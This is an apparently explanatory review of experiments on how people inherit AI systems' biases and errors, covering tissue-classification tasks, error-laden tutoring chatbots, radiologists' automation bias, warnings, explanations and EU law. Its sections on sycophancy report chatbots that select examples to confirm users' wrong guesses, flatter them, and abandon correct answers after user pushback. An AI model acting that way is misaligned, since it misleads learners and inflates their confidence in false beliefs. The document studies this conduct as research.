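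The case for consistency starts from the faces task, where the network's answers shifted people further than other people's answers did. But the network was also about three times as biased, and dividing each shift by the bias available gives a different picture:

| Actual source | Source participants believed in | Share of the available bias learned |
|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 42% |
| People | AI | About 50% |
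| Network | Person | About 25% |
| People | Person | About 20% |

On this measure, what people believed about the source mattered much more than the actual source. The shares for human answers are very rough because they are calculated by dividing by a bias of only 5 points. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that people learned more readily from the network because it was consistent.

The dots task doesn't show whether consistency explains how fast people learn a bias either, because the noisy algorithm had no bias to learn and the biased one wasn't especially consistent. A fair test would use two algorithms with the same average bias, one that always errs by about 25 points and one whose errors vary widely. If people learned the bias equally fast from both, consistency would not be the explanation.

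The evidence for trust is better, because Glickman and Sharot changed only the label on the answers. People who believed that the network's answers came from another participant reached 55.3% in the last block. If they also started near 50%, the simple model gives an *a* of about 0.0015, less than a third of its value when the same answers were labelled as AI.

People also seem to have this trust from the start. Vicente and colleagues deliberately didn't tell the medical students how accurate the AI was. Afterwards, the students who had worked with it trusted AI advice in health as much as those who hadn't, even though ten of its labels were wrong. The researchers suggest that people treat a capable machine like an admired expert, whose habits learners tend to copy.

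Trust can't simply mean overestimating the AI's accuracy, though. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants who had received no information about accuracy slightly overestimated the AI's error rate, putting it at 22%, yet they followed its wrong labels 29% of the time. People may trust the AI because they think it is more accurate than they are, but none of these experiments directly compared people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy with their beliefs about their own. This explanation would be less plausible if people who think they are more accurate than the AI learned its bias just as fast.

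### Eye-catching labels and fading attention

In the tissue task, the AI gave its verdict as a single word on an orange or blue label. Vicente and Matute suggest that the label drew attention away from the sample, which takes effort to judge. This could explain why people who can do the task almost perfectly alone make mistakes when the label is wrong.

Distraction can't explain learning in general. In the faces and dots tasks, people answered before they saw the AI's answer, so no label could distract them, and they still became biased. Benk and Miller's study also suggests that the AI's recommendation matters more than the amount of information on the screen. One group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty with AI help but got no recommendation, and its standard of evidence didn't clearly differ from the control group's. Another group had both the exploration tool and a recommendation,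 and its standard fell. Researchers could test the role of attention in the tissue task by showing the label in small grey type, or only after the participant has answered. If people made as many errors as before, distraction would be a poor explanation.

Vicente and Matute also think that people check less as they get used to the AI. In two of their experiments, participants misclassified more of the last five wrongly labelled samples than of the first five. The same happened in two of the three later experiments in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, but in the other, the change could have been due to chance. Tiredness could also cause errors to rise, although people who worked without the AI didn't get worse in the same way.

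People who were gradually learning the AI's cutoff would make more errors on the later samples however carefully they looked, so a rise in errors doesn't necessarily mean they were checking less. The faces task gives some reason to prefer the learning explanation, because people there didn't switch to the AI's answer more often as the session went on. But switching is a deliberate choice and may not reflect how closely someone looked.

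Time would be a more direct measure. Benk and Miller's participants took 29 seconds per decision with a plain recommendation and 49 seconds when they explored the evidence without one. This fits the idea that a ready answer saves effort, but the tools for exploring the evidence also take time to use, and these averages don't show whether people sped up over the session. Eye tracking in the tissue task could rule out declining attention as the cause if it showed that people looked at the late samples for as long as the early ones and still made more errors on the late ones.

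### Nothing to expose the error

People in the tissue and dots tasks never found out the right answers while they worked with the AI. This matters because, according to *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, feedback about outcomes helps people recognise reliable sources and judge both their own accuracy and the AI's. The article adds that feedback can help them decide how to combine their own judgements with the AI's.

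Lack of feedback can let a bias survive, but it doesn't explain why people move towards the AI in the first place. People can also sometimes correct themselves without feedback, as they did with the faces before the AI appeared. Feedback may not be enough to prevent a shift either. Benk and Miller gave feedback in the first ten trials, and two groups that received recommendations then lowered their standard further in the ten trials without it. Losing feedback can't explain this on its own, because the control group lost it too.

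Researchers could repeat the tissue task but reveal the correct answer after every sample, so that people see the AI fail on ten similar samples. If people still made the same error when working alone, the lack of feedback would matter less than it seems to. A harder and more realistic test would give feedback on only some cases, as in much of medicine.

### Open while uncertain

The psychologist Celeste Kidd and the AI researcher Abeba Birhane argued in *Science* in 2023 that the moment at which people consult an AI makes its errors especially harmful. Their argument has several steps:

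1. People turn to a chatbot when they are unsure about something, which is when they are most open to changing their minds.
2. The chatbot answers fluently and confidently, without the pauses and phrases such as "I think" that signal doubt in human speech. People form stronger and longer-lasting beliefs when a source seems confident and knowledgeable.
3. The answer removes their uncertainty, even if it is wrong, and with it their curiosity.
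4. They then give less weight to later evidence, so a correction comes too late.

Kidd and Birhane add that repetition strengthens a false belief, even one that contradicts what a person already knows. They based these claims on earlier research into learning and curiosity, and did not run an experiment with an AI.

Later results only partly support the first step. People closed three quarters of the gap in the faces task, where they were right only 63% of the time when working alone, and much less of it in the tissue task, where they were almost always right. But the two tasks differ in many other ways. Within the tissue task, people should be most uncertain about the 50/50 samples, because the rule gives no answer for them. Among the medical students, earlier use of the AI changed the answers to these samples by 37 percentage points, compared with 25 for the 40/60 samples. In Vicente and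 Matute's Experiment 3, however, the change was larger for the 40/60 samples (26 points) than for the 50/50 ones (21 points). Uncertainty may help an AI's bias spread, but people also learned the bias where they had little reason for doubt.

The claim that corrections come too late has less support so far. The experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues come close to testing it, since participants had been unsure about the theories. When people the AI had misled were corrected immediately, their belief fell below its starting level. This is evidence against the idea that a false answer becomes fixed as soon as it removes someone's doubt, but the belief could still become fixed later. A stronger test would correct some people at once and others a month later, and compare people who were unsure at the start with people who already had an opinion.

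### When learning from an AI is rational

Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from an AI can be "perfectly rational" for someone who believes it is better at the task, even if the learning transmits a bias. People who pick up an AI's bias are therefore not necessarily lazy or gullible.

Suppose you estimate that 40% of the dots moved to the right, and the algorithm estimates 65%. Over many trials, its estimates are usually higher than yours. Either you tend to guess too low or the algorithm tends to guess too high, and without the true percentages you can't tell which. If you think the algorithm is probably more accurate than you are, you should attribute most of the difference to your own error and raise your estimates. This is the right response to the accurate algorithm, but it also leads you to copy the biased algorithm's error.

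The belief was wrong in two of the three tasks, where people would have done better to ignore the AI. In the dots task, the biased algorithm was off by 25 points on average, while people working alone were off by 15. The tissue AI was right 83% of the time, while people without it were right almost 99% of the time. In the faces task, the AI was slightly better than people. Participants had no way of knowing these figures, so their trust may have been reasonable.

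People can learn an AI's bias even when they have good reason to believe it is accurate overall. If a diagnostic program reads 95% of all scans correctly and a doctor reads 90% correctly, the doctor has good reason to learn from the program. But the program's errors might all be on one kind of scan, which the doctor read correctly before learning from it. The doctor can't tell from the overall figure when to stop learning from the program, because that depends on its accuracy for that kind of scan.

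## What do learners take from an AI that is wrong or too agreeable?

Someone learning a new subject from a chatbot can't fall back on existing skill the way a doctor with a flawed diagnostic program can still read scans without it. In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (2025), Li, Song and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot that taught statistics, and learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting them. A chatbot can also mislead learners without saying anything false if it keeps choosing examples that fit what they already think.

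### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025) describes a study in which 177 college students and adult learners took an introductory statistics lesson on a site resembling an online course. They worked through practice problems and could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. For some of them, the chatbot made a specific factual error about the topic they were studying. Participants could also use an online textbook and search engines, and they could earn a small bonus by reporting problems with a button under each answer.

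People who encountered the chatbot's errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for people whose chatbot made none. They had the chatbot at hand while they practised, so part of this drop may come from going along with its answers. But Li and colleagues also found that errors people didn't notice harmed their learning and lowered their belief in their own ability. Assignment to the groups wasn't fully random, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but those differences would have to be large to explain why accuracy fell by half.

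Many learners checked an answer only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which works poorly for beginners. Others assumed the chatbot knew better. Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors more often. Non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots were less likely to report errors. The drop in practice scores was largest among women and among people who knew little about statistics beforehand.

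In a follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (2026), Li and colleagues changed how the chatbot wrote. Shorter answers helped learners detect errors that involved faulty logic, but didn't make them consult other sources more. A version that always expressed uncertainty, and so gave no clue as to which answers were wrong, led people to adopt fewer wrong answers but had mixed effects on learning.

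### Wrong explanations that still help

Errors in an AI's feedback don't always stop people from learning. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups for twelve maths problems. One group received no feedback. The others received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the messages. The group whose feedback was always correct and the group whose feedback always contained errors both improved more than the group that received no feedback.

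Steinbach and colleagues think that people noticed the constant errors and so studied the feedback harder. Learners who saw constant errors did spend more time and feel more confused than those without feedback, and people rated the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. The group with errors in half of its messages showed no significant improvement. Occasional errors may do more harm because people keep trusting the source, but the result could also be due to chance.

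The type of error probably matters too. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues found that people learned more from AI explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers than from seeing only the correct answer, though less than from correct explanations. An explanation with an arithmetic error can still show the right method, while a wrong definition of a statistical term may lead to mistakes in every problem that uses the term.

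The harm errors do also depends on how often learners encounter them. During a trial in British classrooms, human tutors reviewed the messages that LearnLM, a Google model for teaching, drafted for pupils. They found factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts, or 0.1%, according to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). Errors can be more common in harder subjects. *VArsity* (2025) describes a university course on power engineering in which 30 students were assigned to look for errors in a solution by OpenAI's o1, a model now well out of date. The solution contained three errors. Eleven students found them all, and seven found none. One student solved the problem alone first and arrived at the same wrong answer as the AI.

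### Guessing a rule from examples

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied how sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with its user, affects learning. They adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1960.

Wason told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. They proposed other sets of three numbers, learned whether each one fitted, and announced the rule when they thought they had it. Most people tested only sets that fitted their own guess. Someone who suspected "increasing even numbers" would try 8-10-12 and hear that it fitted. But the rule was any three increasing numbers, so only a set that broke their guess but fitted the rule, such as 1-2-3, could have exposed the mistake. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) reports that 6 of the 29 participants were right the first time they announced a rule and 21 found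 it eventually.

Testing sets that fit one's guess works well when what one is looking for is rare. It fails when the guess is narrower than the real rule, because every test then comes back positive.

In Batista and Griffiths' version, the hidden rule is that all three numbers must be even, and an AI supplies the examples. Suppose a learner sees 2-4-6 and thinks two rules equally likely: "even numbers in increasing order" and "any three even numbers". The learner wrongly guesses the first and tells the AI. If the AI picked examples at random from those the rule allows, an increasing one would be six times as likely under the learner's guess as under the real rule, because three different numbers can appear in six orders and only one is increasing. The table shows how confident a learner who reasons this way should be in the guess.

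| Round | AI fits examples to the guess | Confidence in the guess | AI picks examples at random | Confidence in the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-4-6 | 50% | 2-4-6 | 50% |
| 2 | 8-10-12 | 86% | 14-4-10 | 0% |
| 3 | 16-22-30 | 97% | 6-28-12 | 0% |

Every example in the table obeys the hidden rule. The first AI has told the learner nothing false, yet the learner is now almost certain of a wrong answer. The second AI could also produce increasing examples by luck, but the chance of two in a row is 1 in 36.

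### Why careful reasoning doesn't help

Batista and Griffiths show that the same thing happens with any set of possible rules. They assume a learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities in light of evidence:

1. The learner sees a first example, works out how probable each rule is, and tells the AI one of them. The more probable a rule seems, the more likely the learner is to name it.
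2. An unbiased AI ignores this guess and draws the next example from everything the real rule allows.
3. The learner raises the probability of the rules that made this example likely and lowers the others. After enough examples, the real rule wins, provided it was among those the learner considered.
4. A sycophantic AI instead draws the example from everything the *guess* allows. The learner updates in the same way, unaware that the guess produced the evidence.

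On average, the update in step 4 achieves nothing. If *h* is a rule, *d*₀ the first example and *d*₁ the one the sycophantic AI supplies, then

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The left side is the rule's probability after the new example, averaged over all the guesses learners might make and all the examples they might get in return. The right side is the rule's probability before that example.

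The two rules in the table illustrate this. Out of 100 learners, 50 name the "increasing" rule, get an increasing example and become 86% sure of the rule. The other 50 name "any three even numbers" and get examples in random order. About 8 of them get an increasing example and also become 86% sure of the "increasing" rule, while the other 42 drop to 0%. Average confidence in the "increasing" rule is therefore 58 × 86% ÷ 100, or 50%, which is where it started. As a group, the learners are no closer to the truth, but half of them have become much more confident in a wrong answer.

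In this argument, learners' only mistake is to assume that the examples are a fair sample. They needn't be lazy or want to be right. A learner who knew that the AI was choosing examples to match the guess would learn nothing from an increasing example and stay at 50%.

### What happened with a real chatbot

Batista and Griffiths tested the prediction on 557 people with OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Everyone started with 2-4-6, stated a guess, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. The AI then showed two more examples, and people gave a new guess and rating after each one. The researchers varied the AI's instructions.

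| How the AI chose examples | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used the ordinary chatbot, in the last row, became slightly more confident, and only about one in 17 found the rule. With random examples, five times as many did. The share who found the rule differed by only 5.7 percentage points between people shown examples that fitted their guess and people shown examples that contradicted it, which could be due to chance. Contradicting examples may not have helped more because they often ruled out very little. For the guess "increases by 2", the contradicting example might be 2-8-14, which still fits "increasing even numbers". Random examples tend to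 rule out several wrong guesses at once.

About 70% of the people who saw random examples still failed to find the rule, and the group's large fall in confidence suggests that many ended up without a good guess. In this group, 16% quit before their final rating, compared with 2% of those whose examples fitted their guess. But even counting everyone who quit as a failure, roughly a quarter of the group found the rule.

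A fifth group used a chatbot that was instructed to praise people's thinking enthusiastically but was given no instructions about choosing examples. Of this group, 11.8% found the rule, no fewer than with the ordinary chatbot. So the choice of examples, rather than flattery, seems to have made the rule harder to find. The ordinary chatbot's choice may not have come from a tendency to please users. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the chatbot may have treated a stated guess as a request to verify it, although training on users' ratings could also teach a model to agree.

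The task took about five minutes, and nothing depended on the answer. The effect could be weaker for political or medical beliefs, because people may hold them more firmly than a guess about numbers, or stronger, because a model may be more likely to agree with users on those subjects.

### False statements and one-sided truths

Errors and excessive agreement call for different checks. A learner can look up a false statement about statistics in a textbook, although few of Li and colleagues' participants caught the errors that way. Looking up an agreeable example such as 8-10-12 won't help, because it does follow the rule. The learner has to ask for what the AI left out, such as an example that would prove the guess wrong. Undetected errors also lowered learners' belief in their own ability, while agreeable examples made people more confident.

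Sycophancy can also produce false statements. Batista and Griffiths cite tests by Fanous and colleagues in which models switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 14.7% of cases after the user disagreed. A student who confidently disputes a correct explanation may therefore lead an AI tutor to replace it with a wrong one. Batista and Griffiths also cite experiments by Rathje and colleagues in which brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants rated the sycophantic answers as better and were more willing to use the AI again, so learners may not choose the chatbot that teaches them most.

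True statements can also influence opinions through emphasis. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) had 1,912 Americans read factually accurate summaries of a 1919 general strike in Seattle and of student protests in 1968. Readers of GPT-4o's standard summaries gave slightly more liberal answers on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, than readers of Wikipedia's (*d* = 0.14, or 2.5 points on a 0 to 100 scale). The effect doubled when the researchers had GPT-4o write with a liberal slant. The comparison shows that GPT-4o's account leans further left than Wikipedia's, but not which is fairer.

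### What people remember

Learners who avoid both problems may still remember little. In *Learning and Engaging With AI*, Marois, Lavallée and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to write 12 short answers on subjects such as the threats to sea turtles. Half used Google without its AI summaries. The other half used Phi-3, a small language model, and could check its answers online. About 30 minutes later, everyone took a surprise memory test. The Phi-3 group got 43.3% right and the Google group 50.6%, but in such a small study that difference could be due to chance.

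How people worked seemed to matter more than which tool they had. In both groups, those who pasted in more of their answers remembered less. Among chatbot users, the 17 who checked at least one answer online scored 51.2% on the memory test, and the 10 who never checked scored 29.8%. But people chose whether to check, so the checkers may simply have been more interested or careful.

### Real courses and longer periods

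There is very little evidence on what students in real courses learn from a chatbot's errors or its agreeableness. In an experiment in Turkey, high-school students who practised maths with ChatGPT solved 48% more practice problems than students without it but scored 17% worse on a later test, according to The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*. Students who used a version that gave hints instead of answers did about as well on the test as those who practised alone. The researchers attribute the lower scores mainly to students relying too much on the chatbot. The Hechinger Report adds that the chatbot's errors may have contributed, but the experiment didn't separate the two causes.

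*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief, 2026) studied 252 pupils in Tokyo, some of whom read that their maths tutoring system could make mistakes. These pupils asked for more hints but made about as many errors as the others. The system's messages contained no mistakes, so the study couldn't show whether pupils would have caught one. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, so the researchers couldn't report what pupils had learned.

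Chatbots may well help students overall. *The calculator analogy* reviews four large meta-analyses from 2025, which generally associate chatbot use with moderate to large gains in achievement. But it notes that there are no long-term studies yet of how chatbots affect learning. Without such studies, nobody knows whether a student who learns a false definition from a chatbot still believes it at the end of the school year or has been corrected by a teacher, a textbook or an exam.

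## Do expertise, warnings or rules protect people?

Experts are harder to mislead than beginners, who know too little to spot a mistake, but they can still be misled. In one experiment, very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when an AI suggested the right answer and 46% when it suggested a wrong one. Warnings also help somewhat. European law relies on people to catch an AI's errors, but those people may have learned the same errors from the AI.

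### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rated each on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a finding is. They believed an AI was suggesting the ratings. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

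| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists' experience made a large difference when the AI was wrong but almost none when it was right. Confidence may partly explain this. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment* reports that the inexperienced radiologists gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill a two.

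The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion. A right suggestion probably raised accuracy, so a wrong one may have lowered the very experienced group's accuracy by less than 37 points. *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

Experts held up better in a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, in 20 brain scans, once with an AI's markings and once without. The AI raised false alarms on some scans. Inexperienced readers called 63% of those scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. Perhaps experts can dismiss a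 mark on a particular blood vessel more easily than a BI-RADS category, which sums up a whole image. But each group made only 30 readings of the false-alarm scans, too few to show that experts are immune.

Doctors can also read an image correctly and still defer to the AI about what to do next. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, doctors training in breast imaging saw risk estimates that were sometimes wrong. When they chose the right BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the estimate in 19.4% of cases. They chose the wrong category but the right plan in 4.3% of evaluations. Testing only how well doctors read images would miss this deference.

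### Physicians trained to use AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who knew about AI as well as medicine. They had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

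Half of the physicians could see GPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Reviewers who didn't know each physician's group scored the diagnostic reasoning. Physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free recommendations and 73.3% with flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by an average of about 28 points.

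The course didn't make physicians in the trial immune, but the trial can't show whether the course helped, because all of them had taken it. The trial also had no group without AI advice, so it can't show whether physicians would have done better alone.

### People who check an AI's work

Many people who review an AI's output are neither doctors nor AI specialists. Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, studied 528 people who screened job applicants for 16 occupations. Without an AI, or with one that had no racial preference, participants chose White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates at equal rates, so they showed no racial bias for an AI to reinforce. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90% of cases. They could see the recommendations as they chose, so the experiment shows that they complied with the AI, but not whether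 they would have kept its preference without it.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, looked for conditions that make people better checkers. They showed 2,784 Americans ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. Participants had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had chosen the errors themselves, and randomly varied three things:

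- **First impressions.** The first three figures were either all right or all wrong. This made no clear difference to how well people checked the other seven.
- **Money.** Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75 if they were among the most accurate 10%. This made no clear difference either.
- **Effort.** Half had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy barely changed.

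The first result can be reconciled with research on algorithm aversion, in which participants could see when the model was wrong. Beck and colleagues' participants had to spot the early errors themselves, and errors they didn't notice couldn't reduce their trust.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with a more negative view of AI missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, even though they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes can't be assigned at random, so sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways, such as how carefully they read. Beck and colleagues point out that AI researchers may be poor at spotting AI's errors because they probably like AI more than most people do.

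Scepticism can't replace knowledge of the subject, though. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors they had to understand the reporting rules to spot.

### Warnings about error

If scepticism helps, a warning might be an easy way to encourage it. Vicente and Matute tested this in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, again using the tissue task, first with the AI and then without it.

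In the first experiment, 175 students read a description of the AI. Some were told that 20% of its recommendations were wrong, some that 80% were correct, and some nothing about its accuracy. The second experiment, with 198 people, used a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third, with 243 people, repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but worked without an AI throughout. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong. The figures for Experiment 2 are averages of two subgroups.

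| Experiment and group | With the AI | Later, alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: no AI | 4% | 6% |

Warned people still did far worse than people without an AI. In Experiment 3, they misclassified 32% of the critical samples while using the AI, eight times the rate of the group that worked alone. An identically worded warning nearly halved the errors people made with the AI in Experiment 2, but the difference in Experiment 3 was small and could be due to chance.

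Vicente and Matute are more positive about inherited bias, concluding from Experiment 3 that a warning reduced people's tendency to repeat the AI's mistake. After the AI was removed, the unwarned group made significantly more errors than the group that had never used it, while the warned group did not. But their conclusion is stronger than this experiment can support, because the difference between the warned and unwarned groups' error rates (15% and 24%) could be due to chance. So could the differences between the groups after the AI was removed in Experiment 1. The three experiments are more convincing together. In each, people who had read about the risk of error had error rates 9 to 14 percentage points lower after the AI was removed than people who hadn't, so a warning probably prevents part of the inherited bias.

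The evidence that "20% wrong" works better than "80% correct" is weaker. People who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors, but that difference could be due to chance too. Vicente and Matute cite earlier work by Kim and Song, who found that people accepted an AI's suggestions less often when they had any information about its performance, however worded.

The warnings don't seem to work by correcting people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy. In Experiment 1, the group with no accuracy information gave the closest estimate of the AI's true error rate, 17%, but followed its wrong labels most often. People told "80% correct" thought 35% of the recommendations were wrong, yet they made more errors than those told "20% wrong", who estimated 27%. Perhaps a warning mainly reminds people to look at the sample before they accept the label.

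The warnings had no clear effect on how people classified samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 2, warned people put 59% of these samples in the category the AI's error suggested, compared with 66% for unwarned people. A warning may lead someone to reject a label that is visibly wrong but help little when the sample doesn't favor either category.

Warnings can also make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite a study by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people less likely to trust a fair model. The tissue task couldn't reveal this drawback, because participants hardly needed the AI for the samples it labelled correctly.

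### Warnings about a particular case

People can't tell from a general warning which answer to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a way to show them, with 72 AI-trained physicians. Each diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three other language models from different families.

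Qazi and colleagues found that physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't show how much of this useful gain came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure. The method depends on the other models not sharing the first one's error. The researchers planted the errors in this trial, so other models had a good chance of spotting them. If all the models had learned the same mistake from similar training data, the light might well be green despite the error.

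A traffic light should mainly make physicians less likely to follow the AI's answers. It might also reduce the bias they pick up from the AI, if they don't learn from answers they have reason to doubt, but the trial didn't test what physicians did afterwards without the AI.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People might also resist wrong advice from an AI better if they have already made their own judgement. In two experiments by Agudo and colleagues (*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, 2024), participants judged defendants accused of various crimes. Wrong advice from a supposed AI made them less accurate, particularly when they saw it before judging for themselves.

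Doctors show a similar pattern. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Duhaime and colleagues, 2025) studied 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI's help. Both groups deferred to the AI more when they saw its answer first, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on the version published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. Physicians deferred especially strongly when the answer came first and included a written explanation.

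Judging first therefore reduces compliance, but it doesn't prevent people from inheriting a bias. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment always judged first and still learned the network's bias. In Vicente and Matute's earlier work, practising without the AI first didn't stop people from following its wrong labels either.

Recording reviewers' first judgements also lets an employer compare them with the right answer, where one later becomes known, and see whether reviewers' standards are drifting. If the employer stores only final decisions, it can't tell whether a reviewer's standards have changed or the reviewer usually accepts the AI's advice.

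### Explanations

An explanation is meant to let people check an AI's reasoning, but it can also make a wrong answer sound right. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of research with clinicians, found 33 studies that measured the effect of explanations on trust. Trust rose in 24 of them, which is an improvement only if people were trusting the AI too little. Only six studies measured safety. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

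In the dermatology study, written explanations raised laypeople's diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points from the same starting level, the AI helps laypeople on average only if it is right more than about 62% of the time (21 ÷ 34). Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced physicians did. Orson Xu, the lead author, explains that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

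The format of the AI's answer matters too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from short descriptions and scans. A control group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis. The last column of the table shows how often radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4. Where it has two figures, the first covers cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct but its diagnosis was wrong, and the second covers cases where both were wrong.

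| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group (points) | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (could be chance) | 25% and 31% |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 (could be chance) | 63% and 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. The last column gives little support for this, since radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with a bare answer. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, which could account for part of the gain. The step-by-step format still did better after the researchers adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the step-by-step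 format had no significant advantage.

The list of five possible diagnoses had the worst results, although doctors normally consider several to avoid settling on one too early. Perhaps the radiologists felt that the AI had already considered the alternatives, and took the first item as its answer.

None of these experiments measured what people did after the AI and its explanations were gone. Explanations could reduce inherited bias if they expose a faulty rule, or increase it if they make the rule easier to learn. Benk and Miller's word task gives some reason to worry about the second possibility, because the largest shift occurred when the recommendation came with an explanation.

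### Labels on AI-written messages

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told an AI expert had written the message, some were told a human policy expert had, and others saw no label. The messages shifted views by 9.7 percentage points on average. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far views moved or how accurate people thought the message was.

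A label can even strengthen an AI's influence. Tomaino's participants argued back less when they thought an AI had written the replies, and people in the faces experiment learned more of the network's bias when they knew the network was an AI. People may want labels for other reasons, but labels don't seem to protect them from persuasion or from learning a bias.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, addresses manipulation in Article 5 and automation bias in Article 14.

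Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably weakening their ability to make an informed decision, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It took effect on 2 February 2025.

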